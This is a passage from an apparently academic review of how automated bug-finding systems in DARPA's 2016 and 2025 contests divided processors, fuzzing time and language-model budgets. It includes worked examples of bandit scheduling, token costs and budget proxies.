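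The replay is good evidence that patching everything was a mistake. Even never patching scores 12,613 points more, and downtime after patches lost about 17,000 points by a direct count that requires no assumptions about opponents.

The replay is much weaker evidence that Mechanical Phish would have won. Its simulated first place is only 1,464 points above the actual winner, or about 0.5 per cent, and DARPA's measurements were not that precise. In each program's first round, when all teams were running identical copies, average availability still differed by up to 1.6 percentage points between teams, and Mechanical Phish had the lowest. The replay also holds the opponents' behaviour fixed, although some opponents may have held back exploits because the available targets were patched. Team Shellphish doubt that this happened often, since the winner patched only ten programs. The team also picked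 the best policy after seeing the results. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues acknowledge in their retrospective that choosing was significantly harder beforehand, when nobody knew how many programs the systems would exploit.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the points lost to missing exploits. Never patching scores 11,387 points more than doing nothing, and that difference is the value of all the system's attacks, or about 760 points for each of the 15 programs exploited. At that rate, Mechanical Phish would have needed to exploit ten more programs to reach second place and 21 more to reach first, which is more than all seven finalists exploited between them. The value of an exploit varies widely, because an early one earns points for more rounds than a late one. Even so, Scriba's patching rule probably lost the team more points than the faults in scheduling did.

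### Mayhem, Xandra and the others

Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the final despite being offline for most of the second half. Team Shellphish reported the details of the outage after analysing data from the game. They compared the seven systems' results but did not describe how their rivals divided up their processors.

| System | Points | Programs exploited | Programs on which others exploited it |
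|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish had the best result in both of the last two columns but finished third. Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second despite exploiting only four programs. Opponents broke into Xandra on two more programs than they did Mechanical Phish, but captured fewer flags from it overall (a flag is proof of one successful attack). Team Shellphish suggest that Xandra could detect attacks and patched only when attacked. This is a rival's guess from the scores, but if it is right, Xandra was following the policy that Shellphish had thought ideal but too difficult.

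Mayhem had exploited ten of its eleven programs by round 49, when it submitted its last flag. After that it found no new exploits, but its programs kept earning points for availability, and it lost no points to new patches. A system could score well under these rules by doing nothing. The simulated system that only connected to the game would have outscored five of the seven finalists.

The final ranking provides little evidence about whose scheduler was best, because the score reflects both the quality of a system's analysis and its policy on patches, and in 2016 the patch policy could easily outweigh the analysis. Mayhem exploited ten programs in half a game, the best rate of any system, and good scheduling may have contributed to that rate.

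### HaCRS: adding people to the workers

Team Shellphish used Mechanical Phish again almost immediately, running it alongside the team's own members in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, for which the team had also qualified. Mayhem competed against teams of people in the same contest. When people explored a target by hand, Mechanical Phish used their inputs as starting points for fuzzing. According to the retrospective by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input.

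This led to HaCRS, a human-assisted cyber reasoning system built on the released code. In earlier arrangements, an analyst decided what to do and ran tools to help. In HaCRS, the software still decided what to do, and it assigned people small jobs called tasklets. It also still judged the results, so people, like the fuzzers, did work that the software assigned and evaluated.

In a typical tasklet, a human helper tried to make a program run code that no earlier input had reached by interacting with it. The helper saw a short description of the program, some previous interactions with it, and a list of messages it could print but hadn't yet. A counter showed how much new code each attempt had reached. Every tasklet had a time limit and a button for giving up, since the remaining code might be impossible to reach. The system passed successful inputs to the fuzzer, which mutated them, and could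 then show the new versions to other helpers.

For the experiment, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues chose the 85 of DARPA's 250 contest programs that used text a person could read and type. They hired just over 300 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and required no knowledge of computer science. Five computing students helped with some programs. Before this, the best automated configuration combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, as in the 2016 final.

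| Configuration | Programs crashed | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Online helpers alone | 0 | 47.2% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 42.9% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 44.9% |
| Fuzzing and human help | 48 | 52.4% |
| All three | 56 | 53.5% |

Human help raised the number of programs with a bug found from 36 to 56. The helpers were most useful on programs that made sense to a person. One simulated a pizza order, with the customer choosing a crust, then cheese, then toppings. The helpers reached 52 per cent of its code, compared with 19 per cent for automated analysis. On six programs that required technical knowledge but had little meaning for an ordinary user, the helpers added nothing to the code coverage of fuzzing alone, while symbolic execution more than doubled it. A scheduler that could identify such programs would save money by not sending them to people.

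The overall gain is larger than it would be on software in general because the programs were selected for readability. The experiment also compared different sets of workers, not different ways of assigning jobs to them, so it can't show that HaCRS chose its tasklets well. The researchers spent about $2,000 on helpers across all their experiments, but did not test what spending the same amount on extra processor time would have achieved.

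The top row of the table is a difficult case for a myopic scheduler. The online helpers crashed no programs on their own, and their inputs were valuable because of what the fuzzer did with them afterwards.

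## Dividing processors and fuzzing time

In 2016, Mechanical Phish had a fixed cluster to use. Systems in the 2025 final could rent machines by the hour, so their builders also had to decide how many to rent for each project. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winning system handled this. Team Atlanta, which built the system, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities.

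### Overlapping projects and falling returns

Kim and colleagues count 55 projects in the final, while Zhang and colleagues count 53. A system had six hours for a project on a single code change and twelve for one on a whole codebase. Up to eight projects could be live at once, and new ones arrived before earlier ones were due, so the system had to commit money to one batch without knowing what the next would contain.

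The projects had between 1 and 55 harnesses each, and every harness was a possible fuzzing job. The number of harnesses was a poor predictor of the number of bugs, as nDPI and shadowsocks-libev showed. The system could learn where fuzzing was productive only by fuzzing, and what it learned soon went out of date.

In *CAROL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the returns from fuzzing fall. Carol is a scheduler that divides processor time among several fuzzers working on the same program. They ran it and several rival schedulers for 24 hours at a time on nine programs from Magma, a benchmark of real software with known bugs inserted. They recorded how much new code each fuzzer reached per turn, giving extra weight to code that had taken longer to reach. This rate fell in 96.7 per cent of 1,841 cases. On eight of the nine programs, the typical fuzzer's rate in the second half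 of a run was less than 5 per cent of its rate in the first half.

Most turns found nothing new, while a few produced large bursts, so a scheduler could not simply move a processor elsewhere once returns dropped. Liu and colleagues divided each run into twelve two-hour windows and ranked the fuzzers in each one. They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Neighbouring windows had a correlation of only 0.059, and the researchers conclude that past returns do little to predict how the ranking will change. However, rankings from two random halves of the same window agreed no better, at 0.057, so two hours of fuzzing was not enough to establish which fuzzer was best even during those two hours.

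### How Atlantis assigned machines to projects

Kim and colleagues list full use of the cloud and language-model budgets among four requirements for Atlantis. This makes sense in a contest where unspent money earned no points. But a system could meet this requirement by running fuzzers that had stopped finding anything. The requirement also doesn't specify how much to spend now and how much to keep for later projects.

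A budget allocator made that decision. When a project arrived, Atlantis started a manager program for it, and the allocator set the project's budget based on the money left and the number of projects still to come. Any money the project did not use went back into the pool. Team Atlanta had reserved 20 per cent of the $85,000 cloud budget for running costs such as networking and storage, which left $68,000, or about $1,240 for each of 55 projects. If the first ten projects had each left $300 unused, each of the other 45 would have received about $67 more. Money left over at the end could not be reassigned because no projects remained, and Atlantis finished with about $11,000 of its cloud budget unspent.

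The team expected these sums to pay for about 1,500 processor cores on a twelve-hour project and 3,000 on a six-hour one, or 18,000 core-hours either way. Atlantis therefore planned to use as much computing on a code change of a few hundred lines as on all 4.9 million lines of Wireshark. A scheduler could have set a better starting point from the size of the code and the type of task, which were known as soon as a project arrived, though an even division is reasonable when nobody knows where the bugs are.

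The allocator also spread each project's computing over its whole window, using as many cores as the budget could support until the deadline. A cloud provider charges roughly the same for 3,000 cores over six hours as for 12,000 over an hour and a half, and later findings earned fewer points. If bugs turned up in proportion to the core-hours spent, the average bug under steady spending would turn up halfway through the window, where the time factor was 0.75. Spending the whole budget in the first quarter would raise the average factor to about 0.94. The real gain would have been smaller, because some fuzzing depends on inputs that other components produce later, and a system needs time to write and test patches. With several projects live at once, Atlantis would also have reached its limit of 57,500 cores for this kind of machine.

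For each project, three 64-core machines ran the manager and shared services, and five 32-core machines ran patching agents. Those 352 cores were a little under a quarter of the 1,500 planned for a twelve-hour project. Atlantis divided the remaining cores equally between two bug-finding subsystems. One was always Atlantis-Multilang, which could fuzz programs in several languages. The other was Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java, depending on the project. This split was fixed in advance and did not change if one subsystem found more bugs.

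### Dividing time and dividing machines

The two subsystems that worked on C projects divided their halves differently. In its account of the contest, Team Atlanta calls Atlantis-C's method time-based and Atlantis-Multilang's space-based.

Atlantis-C had up to 15 machines for a project, however many harnesses there were. It divided the window into 20-minute epochs. A job was one harness built for one fuzzing program, and at the start of each epoch the scheduler took one job per machine from a queue. When the queue was empty, the scheduler refilled it by weighted random sampling, so jobs with higher weights tended to run more often. Every job with a weight above zero eventually got a turn, which prevented the starvation that a strict priority order can cause. On nDPI, one pass through all 55 harnesses with a single fuzzing program would have taken 15 machines four epochs, or 80 minutes.

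Atlantis-Multilang calculated how much money was available for each harness and rented machines to match, so that all the harnesses could run in parallel for the whole window. On a twelve-hour project, its half of the remaining computing was about 570 cores, or roughly ten per harness on nDPI.

Running every harness at once avoids the overhead of switching and makes a slow start matter less. The first version of Atlantis-C gave each fuzzer a short time limit to start and sometimes treated a slow one as broken. The team then allowed a whole epoch for starting, so Atlantis-C could take 20 minutes to detect that a fuzzer was broken. A job that Meister killed in 2016 might have to start again from nothing, but Atlantis-C regularly saved the useful inputs for each harness and loaded them the next time that harness ran.

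Kim and colleagues say they used epochs mainly so that Atlantis-C's scheduler could respond to new information during a project, by changing a job's weight or ending an epoch early. On projects that concerned a code change, the most useful information was whether a harness could reach the changed code. To test this quickly, Atlantis-C compiled each harness with and without the change, using settings that make the compiler remove code that can never run. If the two programs were identical, the change had no effect on that harness, and Atlantis-C stopped fuzzing it.

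More thorough analysis was too slow to finish before fuzzing began. In the team's tests, it took several hours on the database SQLite, and on curl it classified some reachable code as unreachable. Atlantis-C therefore ran this analysis alongside the fuzzers and applied the results in later epochs. Some of the results came from a fuzzer that aims for a chosen line of code. If this fuzzer could reach the line from some harnesses but not others, Atlantis-C disabled the others. If it could not reach the line from any of them, Atlantis-C left them all running, on the assumption that the analysis was probably wrong.

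The scheduler also used crashes, static analysis warnings and the health of each fuzzer to identify which jobs were relevant or broken. None of these signals estimated the value of running a harness for another 20 minutes.

Smaller scheduling decisions were spread throughout the system. Atlantis-Multilang, for example, had a language model flag suspicious lines of code, then favoured inputs that reached them. It chose half of its inputs this way, a quarter at random from those that had reached at least one flagged line, and the last quarter completely at random. The random choices were included in case the model was wrong.

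Atlantis-C tested new inputs in a separate component, which set aside any that took longer than a second and returned to them only when its main queue was empty. But an input that ran for 25 seconds could count as a proof of vulnerability. If the main queue never emptied, the component would never have run the slow inputs long enough to identify any that qualified.

### Why Atlantis kept its subsystems apart

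Team Atlanta wanted the other subsystems to keep running if one failed. Atlantis-C took the riskier approach of rebuilding each target with extra code to guide its own fuzzers. These builds could fail or produce an unstable program. Atlantis-Multilang made no such changes during the build and relied on the standard fuzzer, libFuzzer.

If Atlantis-C's preferred fuzzer itself crashed more than ten times in one epoch on a harness, Atlantis-C would switch to AFL++, which was more stable, and if that failed too, to libFuzzer. If all three failed, Atlantis-Multilang would still be fuzzing the same harness on other machines. Each project also had its own manager, so one manager could fail without stopping work on the other projects. The separation was weaker at the top of the system, where a single web server received every project and a single proxy handled all the language-model calls.

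The subsystems did exchange useful inputs through a shared directory. It was meant only for ordinary inputs, but during the final Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java put proofs of vulnerability in it, and Atlantis-Multilang reported 23 of them as its own. Ten were duplicates, which did little harm because a duplicate proof did not lower the accuracy multiplier.

Because the subsystems ran independently, they duplicated work. On the C projects, Atlantis-Multilang produced 76 proofs that passed the organisers' automatic check and Atlantis-C produced 18, although the plan gave them equal computing. Atlantis-C also produced 68 duplicates, compared with one for Atlantis-Multilang, so it often found the same bugs later. These figures come from incomplete logs. A scheduler that moved machines to the more productive subsystem would probably have found more bugs in a final where both worked, but a fault in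 Atlantis-Multilang would then have affected more than half the computing.

Nearly half of all of Atlantis's accepted proofs came from the part of Atlantis-Multilang that simply ran the supplied harness with a standard fuzzer. Kim and colleagues caution that other components often found the inputs that made these discoveries possible, so the figure doesn't mean processor time alone would have been enough.

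### Buttercup and Artiphishell

Much less is known about how two of the other finalists divided their processors. Trail of Bits built Buttercup around fixed workflows that break a project into well-defined subtasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, Buttercup ran several copies of the standard fuzzers in parallel and shared inputs among them. Like Atlantis, it would have needed a rule for assigning those copies to harnesses, but their profile of the system doesn't include one.

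Artiphishell, the 2025 system from Team Shellphish, had 53 components, including some C fuzzers beyond the standard ones. The team wrote its own orchestrator, which started components on demand and passed data between them. This resembles Mechanical Phish, where new results in the database led to new jobs. It is unclear from the description whether Artiphishell also ranked jobs by priority and killed the less important ones, as Meister did.

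### BandFuzz

The equal split in Atlantis and the weights in Atlantis-C were not based on measurements of how productive each harness was. BandFuzz does learn from measured returns. It is a scheduler associated with the team behind BugBuster, which finished sixth in 2025. *BandFuzz* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs ten fuzzers on one program and repeatedly chooses which one gets the processor next.

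They treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others in case one is better. In BandFuzz, each fuzzer is a slot machine, and each play runs that fuzzer for about two minutes.

BandFuzz rewards a fuzzer for reaching new branches in the code, and pays more for branches that have been hard to reach:

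reward for a new branch = current round − round in which BandFuzz first reached the block of code before it

Suppose BandFuzz reached a password check in round 10, but no fuzzer got past it until round 50. The branch that leads past the check earns 40. If the same input then takes another new branch straight after the check, that branch earns 0, because the block before it is also new in round 50. BandFuzz adds up the rewards for the turn and rescales the total to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest totals so far. One unusually large total therefore shrinks the rescaled values of later ones. If the smallest total so far were 0 and the largest 1,000, a total of 40 would become 0.04.

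The scheduler turns the rescaled reward into a success or a failure at random, so a reward of 0.3 has a 30 per cent chance of counting as a success. It then updates a Beta distribution for that fuzzer, which represents what is known about the fuzzer's success rate:

after a success: α → α + 1
after a failure: β → β + 1

Both numbers start at 1, so every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. BandFuzz chooses the next fuzzer by Thompson sampling, which draws one random value from each fuzzer's distribution and picks the fuzzer with the highest value. Before it runs, that fuzzer receives all the inputs the others have found.

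Because returns change over time, BandFuzz resets all its distributions to their starting point every two hours. On a single processor, two hours allows about 60 turns, or an average of six for each of the ten fuzzers. That is very little evidence for ranking them, though the fuzzers that the scheduler favours get more turns and so build up evidence faster.

Shi and colleagues tested BandFuzz on 21 programs from Google's FuzzBench benchmark, running each fuzzer ten times on each program for 24 hours on one core. BandFuzz's coverage score averaged 95.26, and AFL++, the best single fuzzer, averaged 94.46. FuzzBench treats differences of less than 1 per cent as random. The two scores were within one point on 15 programs. BandFuzz led by more than a point on five others, including by almost ten points on the font library FreeType, and AFL++ led by almost 13 on the networking program OpenThread.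 So learned scheduling helped a lot on a few programs and made a negligible difference on most. BandFuzz also won an international fuzzing competition.

Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared schedulers by the number of bugs triggered. They gave each scheduler the same six fuzzers and six cores, and used BandFuzz's reward for all of them.

| Method | Average bugs per run, summed over nine programs |
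|---|---|
| BandFuzz | 28.4 |
| autofz | 28.8 |
| LEGION | 29.0 |
| Best single fuzzer for each program, chosen afterwards | 32.0 |
| Carol | 34.2 |

All three older schedulers did worse than the best single fuzzer running alone, though nobody could have known in advance which fuzzer that was. Carol's advantage came from extra information, such as how long a fuzzer had gone without finding anything and what kind of code it was reaching. Carol's total fell to 28.0 when the researchers removed this information. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, report that BandFuzz outperformed autofz, a greedy scheduler, but they measured code coverage on different programs. Liu and colleagues' low figure for BandFuzz deserves some caution, because they wrote their own version of it and were promoting a rival scheduler.

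It is unclear whether BandFuzz ran in the 2025 final. BugBuster ran several fuzzers in parallel and shared inputs among them, so a scheduler of this kind would have suited it. But Zhang and colleagues say the team consistently simplified the academic techniques it adopted, so BugBuster may not have used the published algorithm. BandFuzz also chooses among fuzzers on one program, so dividing a contest budget among harnesses and projects would have required another layer.

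### An example with two harnesses

The same mathematics could be used to choose between harnesses. Suppose a machine has run harnesses A and B for eight time slices each, starting with a Beta(1,1) prior for both. If a slice counts as a success when it reaches new code, A has had one success and B has had three.

| Harness | Successes | Failures | Distribution | Mean | Chance of the next slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
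| A | 1 | 7 | Beta(2,8) | 2/10 = 0.2 | 15% |
| B | 3 | 5 | Beta(4,6) | 4/10 = 0.4 | 85% |

Thompson sampling draws a value from each harness's distribution and gives the slice to the harness with the higher value, whereas an equal split would keep giving each harness half the slices. A typical pair of draws might be 0.18 for A and 0.37 for B, so B gets the slice. Occasionally A draws higher, for example 0.33 to B's 0.25, and gets it instead. The last column gives each harness's chance of getting the slice, which is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the better of the two.

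If the true success rates are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, an equal split of the next 100 slices will produce about 30 successes. Thompson sampling would produce about 37 if its shares stayed fixed, and more in practice, since they would shift towards B as evidence accumulated. Giving every slice to B would produce about 40. But on the evidence so far, A has about a one in seven chance of being better, and a scheduler that stopped giving slices to A would not detect it if it were.

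The example assumes that the success rates stay the same, which the measurements by Liu and colleagues contradict. Suppose B has now run dry. It takes ten failures in a row to bring its mean down to A's:

4 / (10 + 10) = 0.2

Ten failures take 20 minutes with BandFuzz's two-minute turns, but three hours and 20 minutes with 20-minute slices like Atlantis-C's, which is more than half the window for a six-hour project. An equal split would have wasted only half of the slices in that time. Learning helps most when slices are short compared with the time a harness takes to stop producing new results. But slices can't be too short, because each harness takes time to start.

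### When new code and points diverge

Like the example, BandFuzz counts reaching new code as success. The contest awarded points for proofs of vulnerability and patches, but these are too rare to learn from because a harness might run for hours before its first crash. Coverage provides some feedback after every turn. It is a sensible substitute because a fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never reaches. But reaching the code is not enough to trigger the bug, and most code has no bug.

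Liu and colleagues found a case where the scheduler that covered less code triggered more bugs. On the XML library libxml2, Carol covered 8,954 edges (jumps between blocks of code), while the best of the three older schedulers covered 9,210. Yet Carol triggered an average of 3.2 bugs per run, and none of the three averaged more than 2.6, because Carol reached more of the places where the benchmark's designers had inserted bugs. The difference in bugs on this program was not statistically significant, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of its size.

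The 2025 rules created a clearer conflict between coverage and score, because on a project that concerned a code change, a crash earned nothing if it also occurred in the original version. Suppose harness A reaches 500 new branches an hour, all in old code, while harness B reaches five an hour, all in the changed function. A scheduler that rewards coverage would give most of its time to A, where no discovery could score. Atlantis-C's test for reachable code would stop A only if A could not reach the change at all, so A would keep running if it could reach the change but rarely did.

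Coverage also doesn't depend on the deadline or on how many points a discovery earns. BandFuzz adapts its choices to their results, unlike Atlantis's even division among projects, but it would divide the processor the same way if a proof were worth 20 points instead of 2.

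## Spending a language-model budget

An hour of processor time has a fixed price, so a scheduler can calculate in advance what a job will cost. The 2025 finalists each had $50,000 in language-model credits, which were harder to budget. Nobody knows exactly what a call to a model costs until the reply is complete, and providers limit how fast a customer can use their models. An agent can also make more calls on its own.

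### What a call costs

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Tokens that the model writes cost more than tokens it reads:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

If input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15 per million, a request with 100,000 tokens of source code and a 4,000-token reply costs $0.30 + $0.06 = $0.36. The system can count the input tokens before sending the request, but not the output tokens.

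The cost of an agent is harder to predict, because an agent usually resends its whole history at every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, a task of 20 steps sends 1.05 million input tokens, which cost $3.15. A task of 40 steps sends 4.1 million and costs $12.30, almost four times as much for twice as many steps. Discounts for repeated text reduce this effect.

An agent can also call other agents. In Theori's system, RoboDuck, the proof-writing agent sends its questions about the source code to another agent, which may need several calls to answer one. The scheduler starts a single job, but the models determine how many calls that job makes. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *OSS-CRS* that a run without budget controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, the credits would have lasted 50 of the final's roughly 143 hours.

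Rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens a customer can send per minute, can leave credits unspent. If they allow at most $500 of calls an hour, a system that saves all its credits until the last 20 hours can spend only $10,000 of the $50,000. A scheduler that saves credits for later projects therefore has to leave enough time to use them. RoboDuck ran thousands of workers at once from a single Python program, and Theori says its scheduler rationed access to the model providers as well as to the machines that ran builds.

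### One request through a metering proxy

Many systems send their model calls through a proxy, a program that sits between the workers and the providers. Chin and colleagues report that five of the seven finalists used LiteLLM, an open-source proxy. The researchers also use it in OSS-CRS, a framework for running the finalists' systems outside the contest.

Suppose a worker in OSS-CRS needs a patch for a buffer overflow. It sends the proxy a prompt, the general name of a model, and a key that identifies the worker's cyber reasoning system. The proxy looks up how much has been charged to that key. If the budget is gone, the proxy refuses the request. Otherwise, it matches the general name to a particular provider's model, adds the account details, and forwards the prompt to the provider. When the reply arrives, the proxy adds its cost to the key's total and returns the text to the worker.

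The provider can also refuse a request because the customer has reached a rate limit or the servers are overloaded. The system can then wait or switch to another model. FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, keeps an ordered list of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and moves down it whenever a call fails. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team wrote its own router because existing ones proved unreliable under the contest's workload. However, Chin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both list the team as a LiteLLM user, so it may have combined LiteLLM with its own router.

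Fallback to another model keeps the work going but can use up the budget faster than planned. If the next model on the list costs five times as much, an outage at the cheaper provider makes every affected job about five times as expensive. Fallback also doesn't help once a shared spending limit is reached, because calls to every model count towards the same total.

The limit may not be exact. Chin and colleagues write in one place that the proxy rejects requests that would exceed the budget, and in another that it rejects requests once the budget is exhausted. These rules give different results when calls overlap. Suppose a system has spent $49.90 of a $50 budget and 40 workers each send a $0.36 request at once. A proxy that checks only past spending lets all 40 through, and the total reaches $64.30. A proxy can avoid this by reserving the highest possible cost of each call before sending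 it, but it will then refuse some calls that the system could have afforded. In the 2025 final, submissions made after a system exceeded its budget didn't count, so it was safer to set the limit somewhat below $50,000.

A proxy like this doesn't estimate the value of each call, so it treats one that might produce a 6-point patch the same as one about code that no input can reach. The teams needed other rules to decide which calls to make.

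### Cheap models first

Lacrosse's patcher moved from cheaper to more expensive models, which can save money. If a cheap attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and an expensive attempt costs C, the average cost of this policy is

c + (1 − p) × C

Trying the cheap model first lowers the average cost whenever its chance of success, p, is greater than c/C, where c is the cost of a cheap attempt and C is the cost of an expensive one. If a cheap attempt costs $0.20 and an expensive one $2, the cheap model has to succeed more than 10 per cent of the time. With a success rate of 40 per cent, the average cost is $1.40 instead of $2.

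This saves money but takes longer, since the expensive model runs only after the cheap one fails. Theori made the opposite choice with RoboDuck, running three proof-writing agents in parallel and accepting the higher cost in order to submit earlier.

Patching was also cheap compared with the budget. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, three times on each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, with a crashing input each time. The 189 runs cost about $120, or $0.63 each. An even share of the credits, about $940 per project, would have paid for almost 1,500 such runs. Lacrosse therefore had little to gain from spending less on patches for confirmed crashes, at least at these prices.

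Escalation also depends on recognising failure. In the same experiment, 53 Claude Code patches passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. If a cheap model produces a patch like that, the system never tries the expensive model.

### Ranking suspicions by confidence

Looking for bugs in a large codebase can use up credits much faster than patching them. RoboDuck's analysers could report tens of thousands of suspected bugs in a project, most of them false alarms. Having an agent investigate one report cost about $0.50, so investigating 10,000 would have cost $5,000, more than five times an even share of the credits.

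RoboDuck first asked a model to classify each report with a single word, "likely" or "unlikely". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and RoboDuck turned these probabilities into a score between 0 and 1 instead of using the word itself. For example, the model might answer "unlikely" for two reports but give "likely" a probability of 0.45 for one and 0.02 for the other. The report with the higher probability is the one to investigate first. RoboDuck took several samples for each report because the probabilities varied slightly between calls.

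Scoring cost about $0.001 per report. Agents then investigated the top 20 per cent, or as many as a spending cap for the project allowed. The table shows how this could work for 10,000 reports, 10 of which describe real bugs. The costs are Theori's, but the assumption that eight of the 10 real bugs rank in the top 20 per cent is invented.

| Policy | Cost | Real bugs investigated | Cost per real bug |
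|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every report | $5,000 | 10 | $500 |
| Investigate a random fifth | $1,000 | 2 | $500 |
| Score every report, then investigate the top fifth | $1,010 | 8 | $126 |

This is close to Russell and Wefald's idea of the value of computation. The $0.001 call is useful because it can change the decision about the $0.50 investigation. But RoboDuck's score estimates only how likely a report is to be true, not how hard the bug will be to trigger or patch. The 20 per cent cutoff also stays the same whether a project has 500 reports or 50,000. On a large project, the agents reach the spending cap before the cutoff. With a cap of $940, they could investigate only about 1,860 of the 10,000 reports, slightly fewer than the 2,000 in the top fifth.

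Artiphishell and Lacrosse instead ranked suspected bugs by combining weighted votes from several models and, according to Zhang and colleagues, several analysis tools. Agreement between different sources may be more reliable than one model's confidence, but it requires more calls or tools for each report. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same reports under the same budget, so it is unclear which finds more bugs per dollar.

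### Time caps and unreachable code

FuzzingBrain limited language-model fuzzing by time rather than by the value of each call. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) reports a cap of 60 minutes, or 45 minutes if the system already had a proof of vulnerability. A time cap is easy to enforce, needs no estimate of how likely a job is to succeed, and frees the worker for other jobs.

The team says the system found most of its vulnerabilities within 30 minutes. This suggests the cap was long enough, but the evidence is limited because runs that stop after an hour can't show what the system would have found later.

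Time is also an imperfect measure of spending. A job waiting for a slow build uses time but no credits, while many jobs running in parallel can spend a great deal within an hour. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each vulnerability and lost a patch on one Wireshark project because the build took up most of that time. Zhang and colleagues found that one of Atlantis's patching agents could fix the bug in the laboratory.

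FuzzingBrain's limits did not stop it from using up its OpenAI credits in one of the unscored exhibition rounds. The system had assigned workers to fuzzers that could not reach the vulnerable code, so no input could have triggered the bug. Each worker still prompted models for inputs, tested them, and sent the failures back with a request to try again, and the models could always generate another input.

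The structure of the system multiplied these wasted calls. Sheng and colleagues give the example of Dropbear, a program for secure remote login, which has 17 harnesses. Compiling each one with three sanitizers produces 51 fuzzers. FuzzingBrain had three strategies for writing proofs for a whole C codebase, and could make up to five attempts with each of five models before giving up. If every attempt took one call and nothing stopped the workers sooner, that would be

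51 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 3,825 calls

If only two of the 17 harnesses could reach the bug, 3,375 of those calls would be useless from the start.

The workers all ran as designed. The mistake was assigning them to those fuzzers, a meta-level decision that better prompts for writing inputs would not have corrected.

The team responded by first running static analysis to find which functions each fuzzer could reach. The system then used the results to allocate resources and stop jobs that could not succeed. It also prioritized AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors such as buffer overflows, over the other two sanitizers. This saved calls but risked missing bugs, since at least one planted bug in the final required a different sanitizer.

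Reachability analysis can also wrongly mark code as unreachable, and the system may then never look for a bug there. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain reports a success rate above 95 per cent for its C analysis on curl, Dropbear and SQLite, but doesn't define success. Team Atlanta's analysis had trouble with curl and SQLite, and Atlantis-C kept fuzzing even when the analysis found no route to the target. This precaution costs little with a conventional fuzzer, but much more when every attempt calls a model.

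In the final, FuzzingBrain spent only about a quarter of its model credits. The new checks probably helped, but the total doesn't show how much, because the projects were different too.

### OSS-CRS and separate spending limits

Chin and colleagues examined all seven finalists' codebases and found that each team had built its own budget controls, with the same kinds of code for tracking costs, enforcing limits and choosing models. OSS-CRS provides these functions to any system that runs on it.

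The person running OSS-CRS writes a configuration file that gives each system a set of processor cores, a memory limit and, if it uses language models, a budget in dollars. When the run starts, OSS-CRS creates a separate key for each system, and the proxy charges each call to the key of the system that made it. A system that overspends can't use another system's credits. When a system tests a patch, the processor time and memory for rebuilding the program also come out of its own allocation.

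The arrangement is less secure if the operator connects OSS-CRS to an existing proxy. OSS-CRS then relies on that proxy to enforce the limits, and some proxies may not be able to enforce them for each system separately.

OSS-CRS divides resources before the run but doesn't manage them once the run starts. The systems can share crashing inputs and patches through a common directory, but each selects its own work. If one system exhausts its $50 while another has $40 left and nothing useful to do, Chin and colleagues describe no mechanism like Atlantis's budget allocator that would move the unspent money to the first.

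To test the framework, the researchers adapted three of Atlantis's bug-finding subsystems and ran them on eight open-source projects. Each run had 16 processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory, up to 24 hours and $50 for model calls. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. This shows that parts of Atlantis can find bugs on one machine with a small model budget. The paper doesn't report how much each run spent, whether any run reached $50, or what happened to unfinished jobs if it did, so the experiment doesn't test the spending limit. A test of the limit could give a system a very small budget, start many calls at once and measure how far spending exceeded the budget.

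The researchers removed Atlantis-C's harness scheduler when they adapted it. OSS-CRS gives a system the name of one harness to run, so the scheduler probably had nothing left to divide among harnesses. The main fuzzers and agents stayed almost unchanged, which is some evidence that they can be useful without their original scheduler. But this is only because a person had already made many of the scheduler's decisions by choosing the project, the harness and the budget.

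### Who chooses the next job

Models influence what happens next in all these systems, but how much control they have varies widely. A program can follow fixed steps and call a model only at certain points. It can get suggested priorities from a model and then apply its own rules. Or it can let a model start and stop other agents.

Buttercup's fixed workflows called a model only where conventional tools were not good enough. In patching, for example, agents found the cause of a crash, chose a strategy and wrote the patch, and another agent analysed any failures. Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it expected mid-priced ones to be enough for such well-defined tasks. Fixed steps also make costs easier to predict, since the designers know roughly how many calls a job will need.

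Conventional code seems to have controlled Lacrosse too. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a preview based on interviews with the teams, describes a component called Optimus Zero that distributed tasks among 300 to 500 fuzzing agents. Lacrosse used language models for tasks that required understanding the code. Trail of Bits presents this account as its best guess, since it had not yet seen its rivals' software.

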